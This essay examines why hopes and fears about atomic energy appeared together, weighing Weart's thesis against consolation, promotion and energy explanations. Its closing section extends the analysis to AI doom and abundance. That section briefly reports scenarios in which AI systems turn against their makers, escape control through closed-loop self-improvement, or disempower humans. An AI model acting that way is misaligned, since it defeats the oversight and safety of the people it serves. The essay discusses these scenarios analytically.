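Promoters can repeat a hope that other people invented. *The Atomic Age* (2016), a collection of images from popular culture, includes a panel from soon after the war promising that atomic energy will help build a new world "far more wonderful" than anyone had dreamed. This was commercial entertainment from a publisher that did not sell reactors. But the panel also says that the atom must be in the hands of "peace-loving nations", which is close to what Truman was saying, so the writer may have picked up the official message without any pressure.

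Hopes from earlier decades are better evidence because neither the AEC nor a nuclear industry existed then. Soddy did want research money and more radium, but if that makes his hopes promotion, then most of what scientists tell the public is promotion too. H. G. Wells had no research to fund, and although he had novels to sell, he could have sold a story about atomic war without adding a world republic.

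People promoted fear as well. After the war, many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for international control of atomic energy, and Boyer titled one of his chapters about them "The Uses of Fear". He found a 1946 pamphlet by the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists among his father's papers. His father, a businessman with little interest in politics, had underlined passages in it. If promoting an idea made it artificial, atomic doom would be as suspect as atomic paradise. But the scientists were warning about a danger they understood better than almost anyone.

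### A trainload of coal

The energy explanation relies only on the comparison between radioactive metal and coal, not on public fear or promotion. William Ramsay made this case in 1911, when he traced both the explosive and the source of power to the same energy released at different speeds. Del Pero extends the idea beyond bombs and electricity, and finds the basic contradiction of everything nuclear in its "excessive power". The weapons were too destructive for any sensible strategy, the waste stayed dangerous for generations, and nobody could be certain that a reactor was safe.

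Del Pero does not offer this as an alternative to Weart, and he also writes that people had "hyperbolic fantasies and dreams" about the atom before anyone split it. But the energy explanation can work without Weart's, as Langer's article shows. In 1940, five years before Hiroshima, Langer expected uranium to provide cheap electricity and power personal aircraft. He also mentioned that criminals could use uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most easily, as a weapon of extraordinary power, so society would have to keep track of all refined uranium.

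A short calculation shows where the explanation works less well. Truman announced that the Hiroshima bomb had more power than 20,000 tons of TNT.

- Energy of 20,000 tons of TNT: 20,000 × 4.18 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.4 × 10¹³ joules
- Coal that gives the same heat: 8.4 × 10¹³ ÷ (3 × 10⁷) ≈ 2.8 million kilograms, or 2,800 tonnes
- Average heat if the same energy comes out over a year: 8.4 × 10¹³ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 2.7 megawatts
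- Electricity from that heat, if a power station converts a third of it: about 0.9 megawatts

The energy that destroyed Hiroshima was about what one long coal train carries. A bomb releases it in an instant and wrecks a city, but spread over a year it would supply a small town with electricity. Visions of doom follow easily from these figures, because a single aircraft could now carry as much energy as the train. Visions of paradise also required believing that atomic energy would be very cheap and that people were poor because they lacked energy. Coal trains had been supplying that much energy for decades without ending poverty.

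Soddy and Langer held the second belief, but the editors of The New Republic doubted it in August 1945. People who had the same figures could thus disagree about the paradise, though few doubted that the bomb could destroy cities. The amount of energy made a better world look possible, but something else must have made so many people think it likely.

### What each explanation predicts

If atomic hope was a remedy for fear, it should follow fear and grow with it. It should come from frightened people or from people who want to calm them, and they should raise the fear before offering the hope as an answer. If hope was a product of promotion, it should appear when somebody has a programme to promote, and come mainly from the promoters, who would have good reason to leave out the bomb.

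If the energy explanation is right, both visions should have appeared soon after 1903, when physicists measured the heat of radium. Scientists and science writers should have been the first to describe them, presenting them as two uses of one power. If Weart is right, both visions should also be old, but they should come from all kinds of people, including those who knew nothing about the physics of energy, and the ruin should lead to the paradise.

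| Explanation | When hope appears | Who voices it | How a text joins hope and fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-image thesis | Before any bomb, along with fear: **fits** | All kinds of people: **partly fits** | The ruin brings about the paradise: **rarely fits** |
| Consolation | After fear, and more when fear rises: **fails before 1945, partly fits later** | The frightened, and those who calm them: **partly fits** | The hope answers the fear: **often fits after 1945** |
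| Promotion | When somebody has a programme to sell: **partly fits before 1945, fits later** | Officials, companies, scientists who need money: **fits best after 1946** | The bomb is absent or in the background: **partly fits** |
| Energy | Soon after 1903, along with fear: **fits** | Scientists and science writers first: **fits** | One power has two uses: **often fits** |

The energy explanation does best on these three tests, mainly because of the early evidence. Most of the scientists who discussed atomic energy before 1938 described a choice between uses, and so did Truman and many magazine writers after 1945. The consolation explanation does worst on timing because people had imagined the atomic paradise decades before there was a bomb to fear.

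A comparison of magazines in eight countries supports the promotion explanation, since hope was often strongest where governments were backing nuclear programmes, as in East Germany, Japan and India. But some of the most ambitious publicity put the bomb first, although advocates of this explanation might expect publicity to avoid it. Eisenhower described the weapons before he proposed an international atomic energy agency. General Electric's cartoon film *A Is for Atom* (1953) opens with its narrator saying that "the shadow of the atomic bomb has been across all of our lives". These promoters were evidently counting on the audience's fear, so their work also fits the explanation that hope was a consolation for fear.

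The tests of timing, speakers and structure leave out Weart's best evidence, the contents of the imagined paradise. In 1948 the National Education Association published a high school study unit, *Operation Atomic Vision*, that told pupils many of them would "reach the century mark" and that nobody would need to work long hours. Weart could see the elixir of life in the first promise. But the unit also predicted cures for cancer and heart disease, which would themselves lengthen lives. The AEC was by then supplying radioactive isotopes to cancer researchers, so the promise of long life could also have come from its publicity about medicine.

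### How the explanations fit together

Some writers blamed the military and its contractors for the public's lack of interest in nuclear weapons after 1963. Boyer objects that these interests had been powerful since the early 1950s, while public concern had risen and fallen, and that something constant can't explain something that changes. The same reasoning applies to atomic hope. The amount of energy in uranium is constant, and the image of transmutation has changed little since the Middle Ages, so neither can explain why hopeful publicity increased in 1947 or why Eisenhower spoke in 1953. The campaigns and the fear of the hydrogen bomb did change over those years, so they can explain when people heard most about the atomic paradise, while the energy and the older images help explain what they were told about it.

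Later campaigners' use of an old image therefore fits both Weart's account and the promotion explanation. The essay *A is for atom* describes such a case in General Electric's film of the same name and in Disney's later film about the atom. The General Electric film shows shining cities, promises bigger harvests, and presents a giant made of atomic energy who is "warrior, engineer, farmer, healer." The essay connects these scenes with the hopes of the first English colonists in America and with pamphlets that advertised Virginia as a Garden of Eden with endless free fuel. It also interprets the title as a reversal of the Fall, because the atom replaces the apple of the children's alphabet.

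The reading of the title is strained, since a film for beginners could borrow from an alphabet book without alluding to Eve. The comparison with Virginia is better, and it suggests that promoters had several old images to choose from. But the colonists' Eden was supposed to already exist across the sea, and nothing had to die before they could reach it. If the film-makers drew on that tradition, they were reviving an old image other than transmutation.

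A picture in *Collier's* from May 1947 comes much closer to transmutation. Announcing a "golden age of atomic medicine", the magazine printed a composite photograph of a formerly paralysed man walking out of a mushroom-shaped cloud, smiling, with his empty wheelchair behind him. Boyer counts the picture as part of the publicity for the peaceful atom, and a reader who was afraid of the bomb might well have found it soothing. There was also a practical reason to connect the bomb with medicine, since isotopes were a by-product of the weapons programme.

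None of this explains why the artist showed the patient stepping out of an explosion, when a hospital would have illustrated the article just as well. Weart's thesis offers an explanation, because the man leaves the cloud healed, as the alchemist's metal leaves the fire as gold. The mushroom cloud was also the most recognisable sign for atomic energy in 1947, and an artist who wanted readers to understand the picture at a glance had few alternatives.

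## Have historians read the bomb back into older texts?

The *Collier's* picture stands out partly because it suits Spencer Weart's thesis so well. A historian looking for death and rebirth will remember a healed man walking out of a mushroom cloud, and may skip a dozen photographs of patients in hospital beds. The risk of selective reading is greater with texts from before 1945, because readers now know that the bomb was coming.

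Hughes (2012), a historian of science at the University of Manchester, has criticised the field on broader grounds. In *What is British nuclear culture?*, he argued that the term "nuclear culture" has little analytical coherence because the historians who use it share neither a definition nor a theory. His article appeared in a special issue of a British history of science journal, whose guest editors, Hogg and Laucht (2012), asked in *Introduction* whether they could even begin to define British nuclear culture.

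### From selection to excuse

The risk of hindsight is clear in Kirk Willis's "The Origins of British Nuclear Culture, 1895–1939" (1995). Willis uses "nuclear culture" to mean the knowledge, imagery and artefacts of applied nuclear physics. He opens with images that he expects any citizen of the atomic age to recognise: scorched cities, cars and liners that run on a fist-sized lump of uranium, beam weapons that shoot down missiles, wild-haired physicists with central European accents, and politicians who know no science. He argues that all of these were familiar in Britain and America before September 1939. In his account, British writers were mostly optimistic about the atom at first and later became pessimistic.

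Willis took his list of images from the world after 1945, mentioning *Dr. Strangelove*, Chernobyl and the newsreels of Nagasaki, and then looked for the same images in earlier decades. This method can affect which images a historian includes. Beam weapons look like an important pre-war image to someone who remembers the 1980s argument over Ronald Reagan's missile shield, but a historian writing in 1960 might well have left them out.

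Weart runs the same risk. Both historians know about Hiroshima, so they may pick out older texts that resemble what happened later. That selection can make the resemblance seem remarkable and lead readers to credit writers such as H. G. Wells with foresight. Scientific American now presents its 1914 review of *The World Set Free* under a heading about Wells envisioning the atomic bomb thirty years early, which no editor could have written in 1914. Wells's admirers can point out that his chemist succeeds in 1933, the year Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. But Wells also wrongly expected the bombs to burn for decades and monarchs and presidents to found a world republic.

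Hughes complains that historians of nuclear culture tend to essentialise the nuclear, treating it as if it had a fixed nature apart from the people who made and used it. Collecting older texts with bomb-like imagery can encourage this habit, and may even excuse the bomb. If a whole culture had been dreaming of atomic weapons for forty years, their arrival seems natural, and the story leaves out the people who ordered, paid for and built them.

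Historians can read older texts in the light of the bomb without excusing it. In *The 19th-century origins of nuclear deterrence*, Fraser (2020) argues that stories about superweapons "prefigured" the atomic bomb, and that the decision to attack Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued an old narrative in which terrible violence leads to peace. But he also criticises the Pentagon's planners, and later presidents who trusted in the same idea.

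Fraser has more trouble showing that the stories influenced anyone. He thinks President Truman probably read a 1910 Jack London story about germ warfare because it appeared in *McClure's*, a magazine Truman took. But the letter in which Truman mentions renewing his subscription is from 1913. The minutes of the committee that discussed targets in May 1945 are firmer evidence. They record that its members wanted the first explosion to be "sufficiently spectacular" for the world to recognise the weapon's importance. A historian can follow this practical reasoning without knowing what the members had read as young men.

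### A play with several meanings

Hughes's counter-example is *Uranium 235*, which the playwright and folk singer Ewan MacColl wrote in 1946 for Theatre Workshop, the left-wing company he ran with Joan Littlewood. It tells the history of atomic science from the ancient Greeks to the bomb. Hughes follows the play through post-war Britain and finds that different people could watch it as a physics lesson, as socialist theatre or as a warning about the next war.

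Hughes concludes that historians should write about many cultures of the atom. He also argues that plays, films and novels helped shape the nuclear age as well as reflecting it. The second point is close to Weart's view that images affect events.

*Uranium 235* is good evidence against the idea of a single nuclear culture. It also gives us reason to be careful about counting images in texts, because we can't learn from a count what audiences made of them. But the play is not relevant to the problem of hindsight, because MacColl wrote it after Hiroshima.

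Selective reading can create an apparent trend, as a smaller example from a later book shows. In *British Nuclear Culture* (2016), Jonathan Hogg contrasts a dark poem that C. S. Lewis wrote about the bomb in 1945 with a calm essay of 1948, in which Lewis advised people to live as before. But Brown's (2016) review of the book points out that the poem is calm too, and quotes its question "What's here to dread?" Lewis had hardly changed his mind, and the apparent change came from reading the poem for its imagery and the essay for its advice.

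The same thing could have happened with the move from optimism to pessimism that Willis describes. As early as 1904, Frederick Soddy spoke of a weapon that could destroy the Earth, and Winston Churchill was still promising parks and gardens in 1931. Willis may be right about the general direction, but a few well-chosen quotations could make it look like a move from pessimism to optimism.

Brown also thinks Hogg's book could almost be rewritten with entirely different sources and keep its argument. He means this partly as a compliment, since it suggests the argument doesn't depend on a few favourite sources. But it could equally mean that almost any set of sources would have seemed to support the argument.

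Van Lente, who found Weart's method vague, also complains that most historians of popular ideas about the atom have covered a single country, and that they have analysed different kinds of sources in different ways. Nobody can therefore combine their results, however solid each study is.

### What hindsight can't explain

Weart has a good reply to part of this. Soddy put a Garden of Eden and its ruin into one paragraph in 1909, thirty-six years before Hiroshima, so the bomb can't explain why he wrote it, though it may explain why historians still read it.

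A claim about imagery also differs from a claim about prediction. As Crease tells it, Weart noticed that the plots of nuclear disaster stories resemble those of stories that predate modern technology. A medieval tale about a magician who loses control of a spell can support his argument without predicting anything. The argument works best where people were wrong, as Percival Lowell was about the canals of Mars, because errors show their preconceptions more clearly. Praise for Wells's foresight may be poor history, but the one-image thesis doesn't depend on it.

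Hughes's complaint about essentialising also needs a qualification, because historians did not invent the idea of the atom as a single thing. David Lilienthal, the former "Mr. Atom", told an audience at Princeton in 1963 that he and his colleagues had followed a "myth" about the atom. They had believed that such a colossal force must pose one enormous problem, and had looked for one enormous solution, putting atomic energy under the United Nations. Zaidi's *Technological Internationalism and World Order* begins with this confession, then shows that the plans of the 1940s were much more varied than Lilienthal remembered. So some nuclear policymakers did essentialise the atom, and historians are entitled to report that as long as they don't adopt the same view.

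None of this shows how common texts like Soddy's were. Ten striking passages from forty years of print could reflect a widespread way of thinking, or they could be nearly all there is. The closest Weart comes to an answer is his count of American magazine headlines about radiation from 1900 to 1940. But the summary that Scientific American published gives a single figure, three-quarters, for headlines that were neutral or evenly divided. That figure combines headlines that express no opinion with a balance between "Curing Cancer with Radium" and "Radium Poisoning", so it doesn't show how often hope and fear appeared together.

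### Electricity, the telegraph and the aeroplane

Even if the pairing was common in writing about the atom, it might have been just as common in writing about other inventions. Lieberman and Kline (2017), in *Dream of an Unfettered Electrical Future*, observe that historians have studied hopes and fears about electricity in particular detail. *Personifying Electricity*, a chapter from Graeme Gooday's book on electricity in the home, opens with two Victorian examples. In 1872 a science writer reported that people compared electricity to "a kind fairy" who could perform miracles on request. In 1881 another expected some people to warn that whoever let this stranger into the house would be blown sky-high or "shrivelled up to a cinder".

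Hopes for electricity also went far beyond what the physics supported. *No Mere Dream*, a study of late Victorian electrical imagination, describes an 1892 article by William Crookes, the chemist who later warned of a wheat shortage. Crookes wrote about wireless communication, electrical telepathy and control of the weather. A historian could make him look like a prophet by quoting only the part about wireless.

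Gooday (2005), in *Electrical futures past*, argues that electrical writers and novelists borrowed from Jules Verne and Edward Bellamy to create self-fulfilling prophecies, hoping that readers would build the future they had read about. Forecasts that came true did so partly because they had worked as advertisements. According to the British Society for Literature and Science's 2010 review of his book *Domesticating Electricity*, Gooday also thinks that romantic and even atavistic ideas influenced which electrical devices people accepted more than dispassionate science did. Weart makes much the same case about the atom.

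People associated electricity with magic, extravagant hopes and danger, even though it involved no transmutation of elements. They feared it could burn a person or a household to a cinder, but they did not fear anything close to the end of civilisation.

Writers associated the telegraph with even less doom. *Invention, Interdependence, and the Lag*, the first chapter of Zaidi's book, describes how British and American writers on world affairs expected the telegraph, the railway and the steamship to draw nations together. Norman Angell argued in the years before 1914 that cheap transport and fast communication were making war irrational. After the First World War, others blamed the trouble on institutions that had failed to keep up with machines, and wanted international bodies to close the gap. In 1929 the American political scientist Pitman Potter still expected something close to a world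 state within seventy years. These writers feared nationalism and backward governments, but hardly anyone feared the telegraph itself, which had no explosive power.

The language used about aviation is much closer to that used about the atom. In Britain in the 1920s, supporters of the League of Nations began to argue that an international body should regulate or even own the world's aircraft. Civil flights would bind countries together through trade, and an international air force would punish aggressors. But bombers threatened to destroy whole cities. In March 1933, fifteen months after writing about the blessings and dangers of nuclear energy, Churchill told the House of Commons that air power might end either war or civilisation. The title of an earlier study of these proposals, Zaidi's *'Aviation Will Either Destroy or Save Our Civilization'* (2011), presents the choice as starkly as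 headlines about the atom did.

*Frankenstein and his Monster*, a pamphlet about the lack of international control, casts mankind as Frankenstein and science, "especially the science of aviation", as the monster. When American broadcasters compared the bomb to Frankenstein's creature in August 1945, they had an old image ready, as Weart argues, but people were also using the same image for aeroplanes.

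Zaidi argues that the aeroplane laid the foundation for internationalist responses to the bomb. After Hiroshima, campaigners applied plans for controlling aircraft to atomic energy, and some wanted to give the proposed air police atomic bombs. This explanation of the hopes of 1945 is shorter and better documented than one that begins with medieval alchemy. It accounts well for the promise of peace, but less well for the promises of slower ageing and cures for disease, which people had not expected aircraft to bring.

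The plot in which ruin leads to a better world was also in print before anyone discovered radioactivity. In Tennyson's poem "Locksley Hall", which he published in 1842, merchant ships fill the sky, then "airy navies" fight among the clouds and a "ghastly dew" falls, and finally the nations form a parliament of man. Truman told a reporter in 1945 that he had carried lines from the poem in his pocket since 1910. Fraser finds the same sequence in magazine stories and novels:

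- In Frank Stockton's *The Great War Syndicate* (1889), a "motor-bomb" can flatten a city. Other countries submit to Britain and the United States, and all of them start to teach English in their schools.
- In Roy Norton's *The Vanishing Fleets* (1907), the Americans invent radioactive weapons, call them "peacemakers" and impose a treaty that fixes every border where it is.
- In London's 1910 story, aircraft drop plagues on China until everyone there is dead. The other nations then promise never to use such methods on one another.

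Only Norton's novel involves radioactivity, and in all three the winners set the terms of peace. Fraser traces these plots to imperial politics and faith in technology, an explanation that doesn't depend on alchemy. The plots support Weart's claim that the image of a world remade through destruction is old, but they count against his claim that old myths became attached to nuclear energy far more than to any other technology. Because Fraser chose his examples with the bomb in mind, however, they can't show how common such stories were.

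The comparisons suggest that visions of doom and paradise appear side by side when a technology is useful in peace and terrible in war. Aircraft and atomic energy were both, but the telegraph was harmless and poison gas was useless to most people. We would expect this pattern from the energy explanation if we extended it from energy to power of any kind.

### Exceptional and ordinary atoms

In *Fun and Fear*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Centaurus*, Sastre-Juan and Valentines-Álvarez (2019) accept that promoters also promised revolutions from the spinning machine, the railway and the internet. But they add that few technologies have seemed as unique in their threats as nuclear technology. They are mainly interested in how people make it seem exceptional at one moment and banal at another, depending on what they want from it.

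The editors take one example, uranium ore, from the historian Gabrielle Hecht. Officials classed the ore as non-nuclear so that companies could trade it like any other mineral. They also presented it as nuclear so that the country with the mines could claim a seat on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The editors also describe a German fast breeder reactor at Kalkar that never opened. An entrepreneur bought the site and turned it into an amusement park, with a swing ride inside the cooling tower and about 600,000 visitors a year.

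Sastre-Juan and Valentines-Álvarez side with Hughes and say they don't want to use "nuclear fun" as a general category the way Weart used "nuclear fear". A plumber at a nuclear power station, a feminist campaigner and a Methodist churchgoer would have feared different things, and each would have felt differently after Chernobyl.

Their work reveals a gap in Weart's two visions. The atom is exceptional in both doom and paradise, so a historian who searches for them will miss texts in which it is ordinary. The apple-picker who told an interviewer in 1946 that he saw no reason to worry also belongs in the history of the atom. If most people thought as he did, doom and paradise may both have been opinions held by a small, vocal minority.

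### A fair test

A better study would choose its texts before anyone knew what was in them. Van Lente's team did something like this for the years after 1945 by reading every issue of the magazines they chose. To test the one-image thesis, the sample should end in 1938, before fission, and use randomly chosen dates from complete runs of newspapers, general magazines and fiction magazines. Researchers would need to report fiction separately, because Weart himself found most of the early fear there.

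The search words matter as much as the dates. Searching for "atomic bomb" would let knowledge of Hiroshima shape the sample, and "transmutation" would turn up alchemy whether or not it was typical. "Radium" and "atomic energy" are safer. The researchers would also collect passages about aviation and electricity from the same issues, then remove the dates, the authors' names and, where possible, the name of the technology. Readers who did not know the purpose of the study would mark each passage as hopeful, fearful, both or neither. If they marked a passage as both, they would also record whether the writer described a choice between two uses or destruction that leads to something better.

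The work would be manageable. Suppose that 5 per cent of passages about aviation combined hope and fear, and 10 per cent of those about the atom did. By the usual formula, researchers would need about 430 passages on each technology to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. They would need many more to compare the kinds of pairing, because only about sixty of the 860 passages would combine hope and fear.

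Weart's thesis would be much stronger if passages about the atom combined hope and fear far more often than passages about aviation, especially in stories where the better world depends on destruction. If the rates were similar, the explanation would have to begin with powerful machines in general. If hardly any passages about either combined the two, historians would seem to have mistaken a few memorable writers for a whole culture.

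## Do AI doom and AI abundance rest on one premise of overwhelming power?

Newspapers were comparing computers with the atomic bomb within a few years of Hiroshima. When a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer went on public display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" (Oxford University Press, 2018). They also warned that thinking machines would put many people out of work, and one newspaper suggested that humans might die out as victims of their own inventions.

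People still compare AI to nuclear technology. Parekh reports in *AI* that at Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, likened selling AI chips to China to selling nuclear technology to North Korea. O'Donnell, writing for MIT Technology Review in 2025, mentions a former chief executive of Google who suggested controlling AI models the way governments control uranium. Both men were thinking of atomic weapons, not of an atomic paradise. But several of the people who fear AI most also expect the most from it, and in this they resemble Frederick Soddy.

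### The argument

AI doom and AI abundance both rest on the premise that AI will soon be strong enough to remake the world. Which one follows depends on whether people manage to control it. If the premise is false, neither will happen in the way its believers expect.

*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows this pattern. In it, a race between the United States and China produces AI systems far more capable than any human. dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that the outcome then depends on alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act on human values. If alignment succeeds, society advances rapidly alongside the new systems, and if it fails, they replace humanity. These endings are alternatives, like the ruin and plenty in President Truman's speeches. The forecast isn't a story of transmutation, because the good ending doesn't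 come about through the bad one.

To see what follows from sharing a premise, let p be the probability that AI becomes this powerful by a certain date, and c the probability that people then keep control of it.

- Probability of doom by this route: p × (1 − c)
- Probability of abundance by this route: at most p × c
- Both together: at most p

If p and c are both 50 per cent, for example, doom has a probability of 25 per cent and abundance at most 25 per cent. Lowering p to 20 per cent, with c unchanged, lowers both figures to 10 per cent. If control improves instead, so that c rises to 80 per cent while p stays at 50, the probability of doom falls to 10 per cent and the limit on abundance rises to 40 per cent. Someone who learns that AI is more powerful than expected should therefore, to be consistent, become both more hopeful and more frightened.

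### Who holds the premise

Amodei has written about the two outcomes in separate essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is about what powerful AI could do for medicine, the economy and much else if people handled it well. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) is about what could go wrong, though Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In the later essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" appearing in about 2027, with 50 million inhabitants, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He refers back to the 2024 essay when he discusses how soon such AI might arrive, so one forecast supports both the hopes and the warnings.

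His colleague Jack Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that it would take hubris or insanity to think that building AI carries no risk, and then that building it is one of the best ways for humanity to advance. He also thinks that the better the work goes, the more likely AI is to become independent of the people who made it, which would make the danger a result of success.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept the premise of overwhelming power as fully as Amodei does. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human at almost every mental task. They expect it to kill everyone because nobody knows how to control it. They disagree with Amodei mainly about control.

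Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who study stories about AI, found hopes and fears in pairs when they surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction. In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), they match four hopes with four fears:

- People hope to live much longer, and fear losing their identity.
- They hope for a life without work, and fear becoming redundant.
- They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, and fear that people will stop needing one another.
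- They hope for power over others, and fear that the machines will turn on them.

Long life and freedom from work were also standard features of the atomic paradise. Since a reactor and a computer program have little in common, this suggests that people bring the same wishes to any technology that seems powerful enough.

Cave and Dihal think control determines whether each hope or its corresponding fear comes true. In a lecture, Dihal explains that a machine would need humanlike qualities to fulfil our hopes, and those qualities would also let it choose not to. This account fits the fear of machines turning on their owners very well. It fits the other pairs less well, because those fears can come true even when control has not failed. A worker can lose a job to a perfectly obedient machine, and a lonely person can give up on friends because a machine does exactly what it is told.

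### Rejecting both visions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case against the premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object that utopian and dystopian visions both tend to treat AI as something like "a separate species". They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades and with people in charge.

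Narayanan explained the reasoning in a talk to machine-learning researchers in Seoul, published in the pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). When factory owners first bought electric generators, they put them where the steam engine had been and gained little. It took about forty years to work out that electricity could go wherever a machine needed it, and to rearrange factories, training and labour law around that. He expects a similar process with AI. A new medicine, for example, often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of people, and no laboratory can do that by computation alone. Some things are impossible for any intelligence, such as an exact weather forecast a year ahead.

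In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) come close to stating the premise that visions of doom and abundance share. They describe a view in which superintelligence is all-powerful and overcomes every obstacle to change. Many heads of AI companies express this view when they promise a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are surprised that some of the industry's strongest critics hold it too, and try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the technology down.

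The premise of overwhelming power combines several claims, and a person can accept some without accepting all of them. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three: AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement; this will quickly produce superintelligence; and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Each claim is about both what will happen and how fast, so a sceptic might be right about the speed but wrong about the direction. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they disagreed with the company heads mostly about the third claim.

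### Harm and benefit without a leap

If the power premise is false, these particular versions of doom and abundance are wrong, but AI could still do great harm or good, because some harms and benefits require much less power than a superintelligence would have. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention the delusions that some people have developed while talking to flattering chatbots, which surprised most observers. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that self-driving cars are already safer than human drivers.

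A more serious case is gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in a 2025 paper of that name. They observe that governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to give people what they want, and voting or going on strike achieves less. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, yet people could permanently lose their influence over the world without any machine seizing power.

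This would be a catastrophe, and it could happen without a sudden leap. It still requires AI that can replace most human work, so it depends on a slower version of the premise of overwhelming power. It is a difficult case for the view that a transformation over decades must be manageable.

In a similar example, Narayanan describes how some safety researchers imagine AI systems that own companies and hire and fire people, and worry about what happens if those systems are misaligned. He thinks such a future would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if the systems were perfectly aligned. If he is right, turning power into abundance requires people to control who uses the machines and for what, as well as the machines themselves.

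Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence" instead of superintelligence. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he says that both the dangers to watch for and the hopes to hold depend on which of these it is, so he agrees that fear and hope share a premise. But distorted intelligence could be dangerous in its own way, so he still has reason to worry if he rejects superintelligence. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has also come to doubt that safety discussions should center on whether AI is about to make itself godlike.

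### What destruction needs and what abundance needs

Abundance requires low costs and shared wealth as well as power and control. Atomic electricity had to be cheap, whereas the atomic bomb only had to explode. In H. G. Wells's novel, atomic engines put millions of people out of work before anyone shared the wealth.

The same is true of AI. A cure for cancer helps nobody until it has passed its trials, a factory has made it and somebody has paid for it. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers can skip all of that. Amodei allowed for some of this in his 2024 essay, where he was more confident that AI would produce inventions than that it would reduce inequality.

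The obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore weaken the case for abundance more than the case for doom. They could reply that attackers face obstacles too, and that society can add more. They call this resilience, and Kapoor and colleagues consider it the most neglected defence against AI's risks. It works well against human criminals but less well against an AI system that acts against its makers, because it might start doing so inside the laboratory, long before any hospital or regulator is involved.

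Narayanan, one of the leading critics of the power premise, accepts part of this point. In a September 2026 note, he wrote that humans can stay in control of AI research as long as they oversee it at enough points, but that their control can break down once AI improves itself in a fully closed loop. He thinks regulators should concentrate on that loop, and he quotes OpenAI as saying that nobody should attempt it until they can do it safely.

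### Old images and true premises

The images behind AI are at least as old as those behind the atom. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) goes back to Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC, who patrolled the coast of Crete and threw boulders at invaders. Hephaestus, the god of metalworking, had supposedly made him. If Spencer Weart is right that old stories shaped what people expected from the atom, such stories may well shape what people expect from AI.

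Even so, we can't judge whether a forecast is true by the age of its imagery. Soddy's work on the atom and the trade in radium water both recalled alchemy, but Soddy was right about the atom's energy and the sellers were wrong about their tonic. People learned this by measuring and, for radium, by counting the injured.

An idea's origin matters when the only evidence for it is that many people believe it. If films and myths would have led them to believe in all-powerful machines anyway, their agreement is weak evidence about real machines. Motives matter for the same reason, since a company that warns about the enormous power of its product is also advertising it, and has reasons to do so whether or not the warning is correct.

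Sceptics have motives as well. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the website LessWrong, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the writer admits to sharing. This may be a fair guess about some readers, but it isn't evidence against the essay, just as a company's financial interest in superintelligence isn't evidence against superintelligence. The power premise is a claim about what machines can do and how quickly the world will change in response, and some of it can already be checked.

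### The evidence in late 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He relies partly on reports from inside the companies:

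- METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year before. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI.
- Anthropic reported that its AI, Claude, was leading more than 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.
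- OpenAI's heaviest users among its researchers went from about $1,000 of AI coding help a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 at the end.

The last of these figures measures how much researchers use AI, not how much they benefit from it. METR's finding is the strongest because it comes from outsiders and concerns the rate of progress itself.

Patel's other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, an AI system had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI systems are automating proof but show very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas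 an AI company mostly wants to know which recipe trains a better model and can find out by trying a great many.

Progress in mathematics has made some of the sceptics' arguments out of date. In his July talk, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great human feats of connecting unrelated fields, except possibly in narrow domains. Patel credits the results that followed largely to AI's ability to connect ideas from different areas. But in his September note, Narayanan set aside AI's creative limitations and argued that even automating every task a researcher can specify would leave the work between the tasks, where he thinks humans will remain the bottleneck. Programmers had expected an explosion of software once AI could write nearly all the code, but many companies have reached that point and are releasing software only moderately faster.

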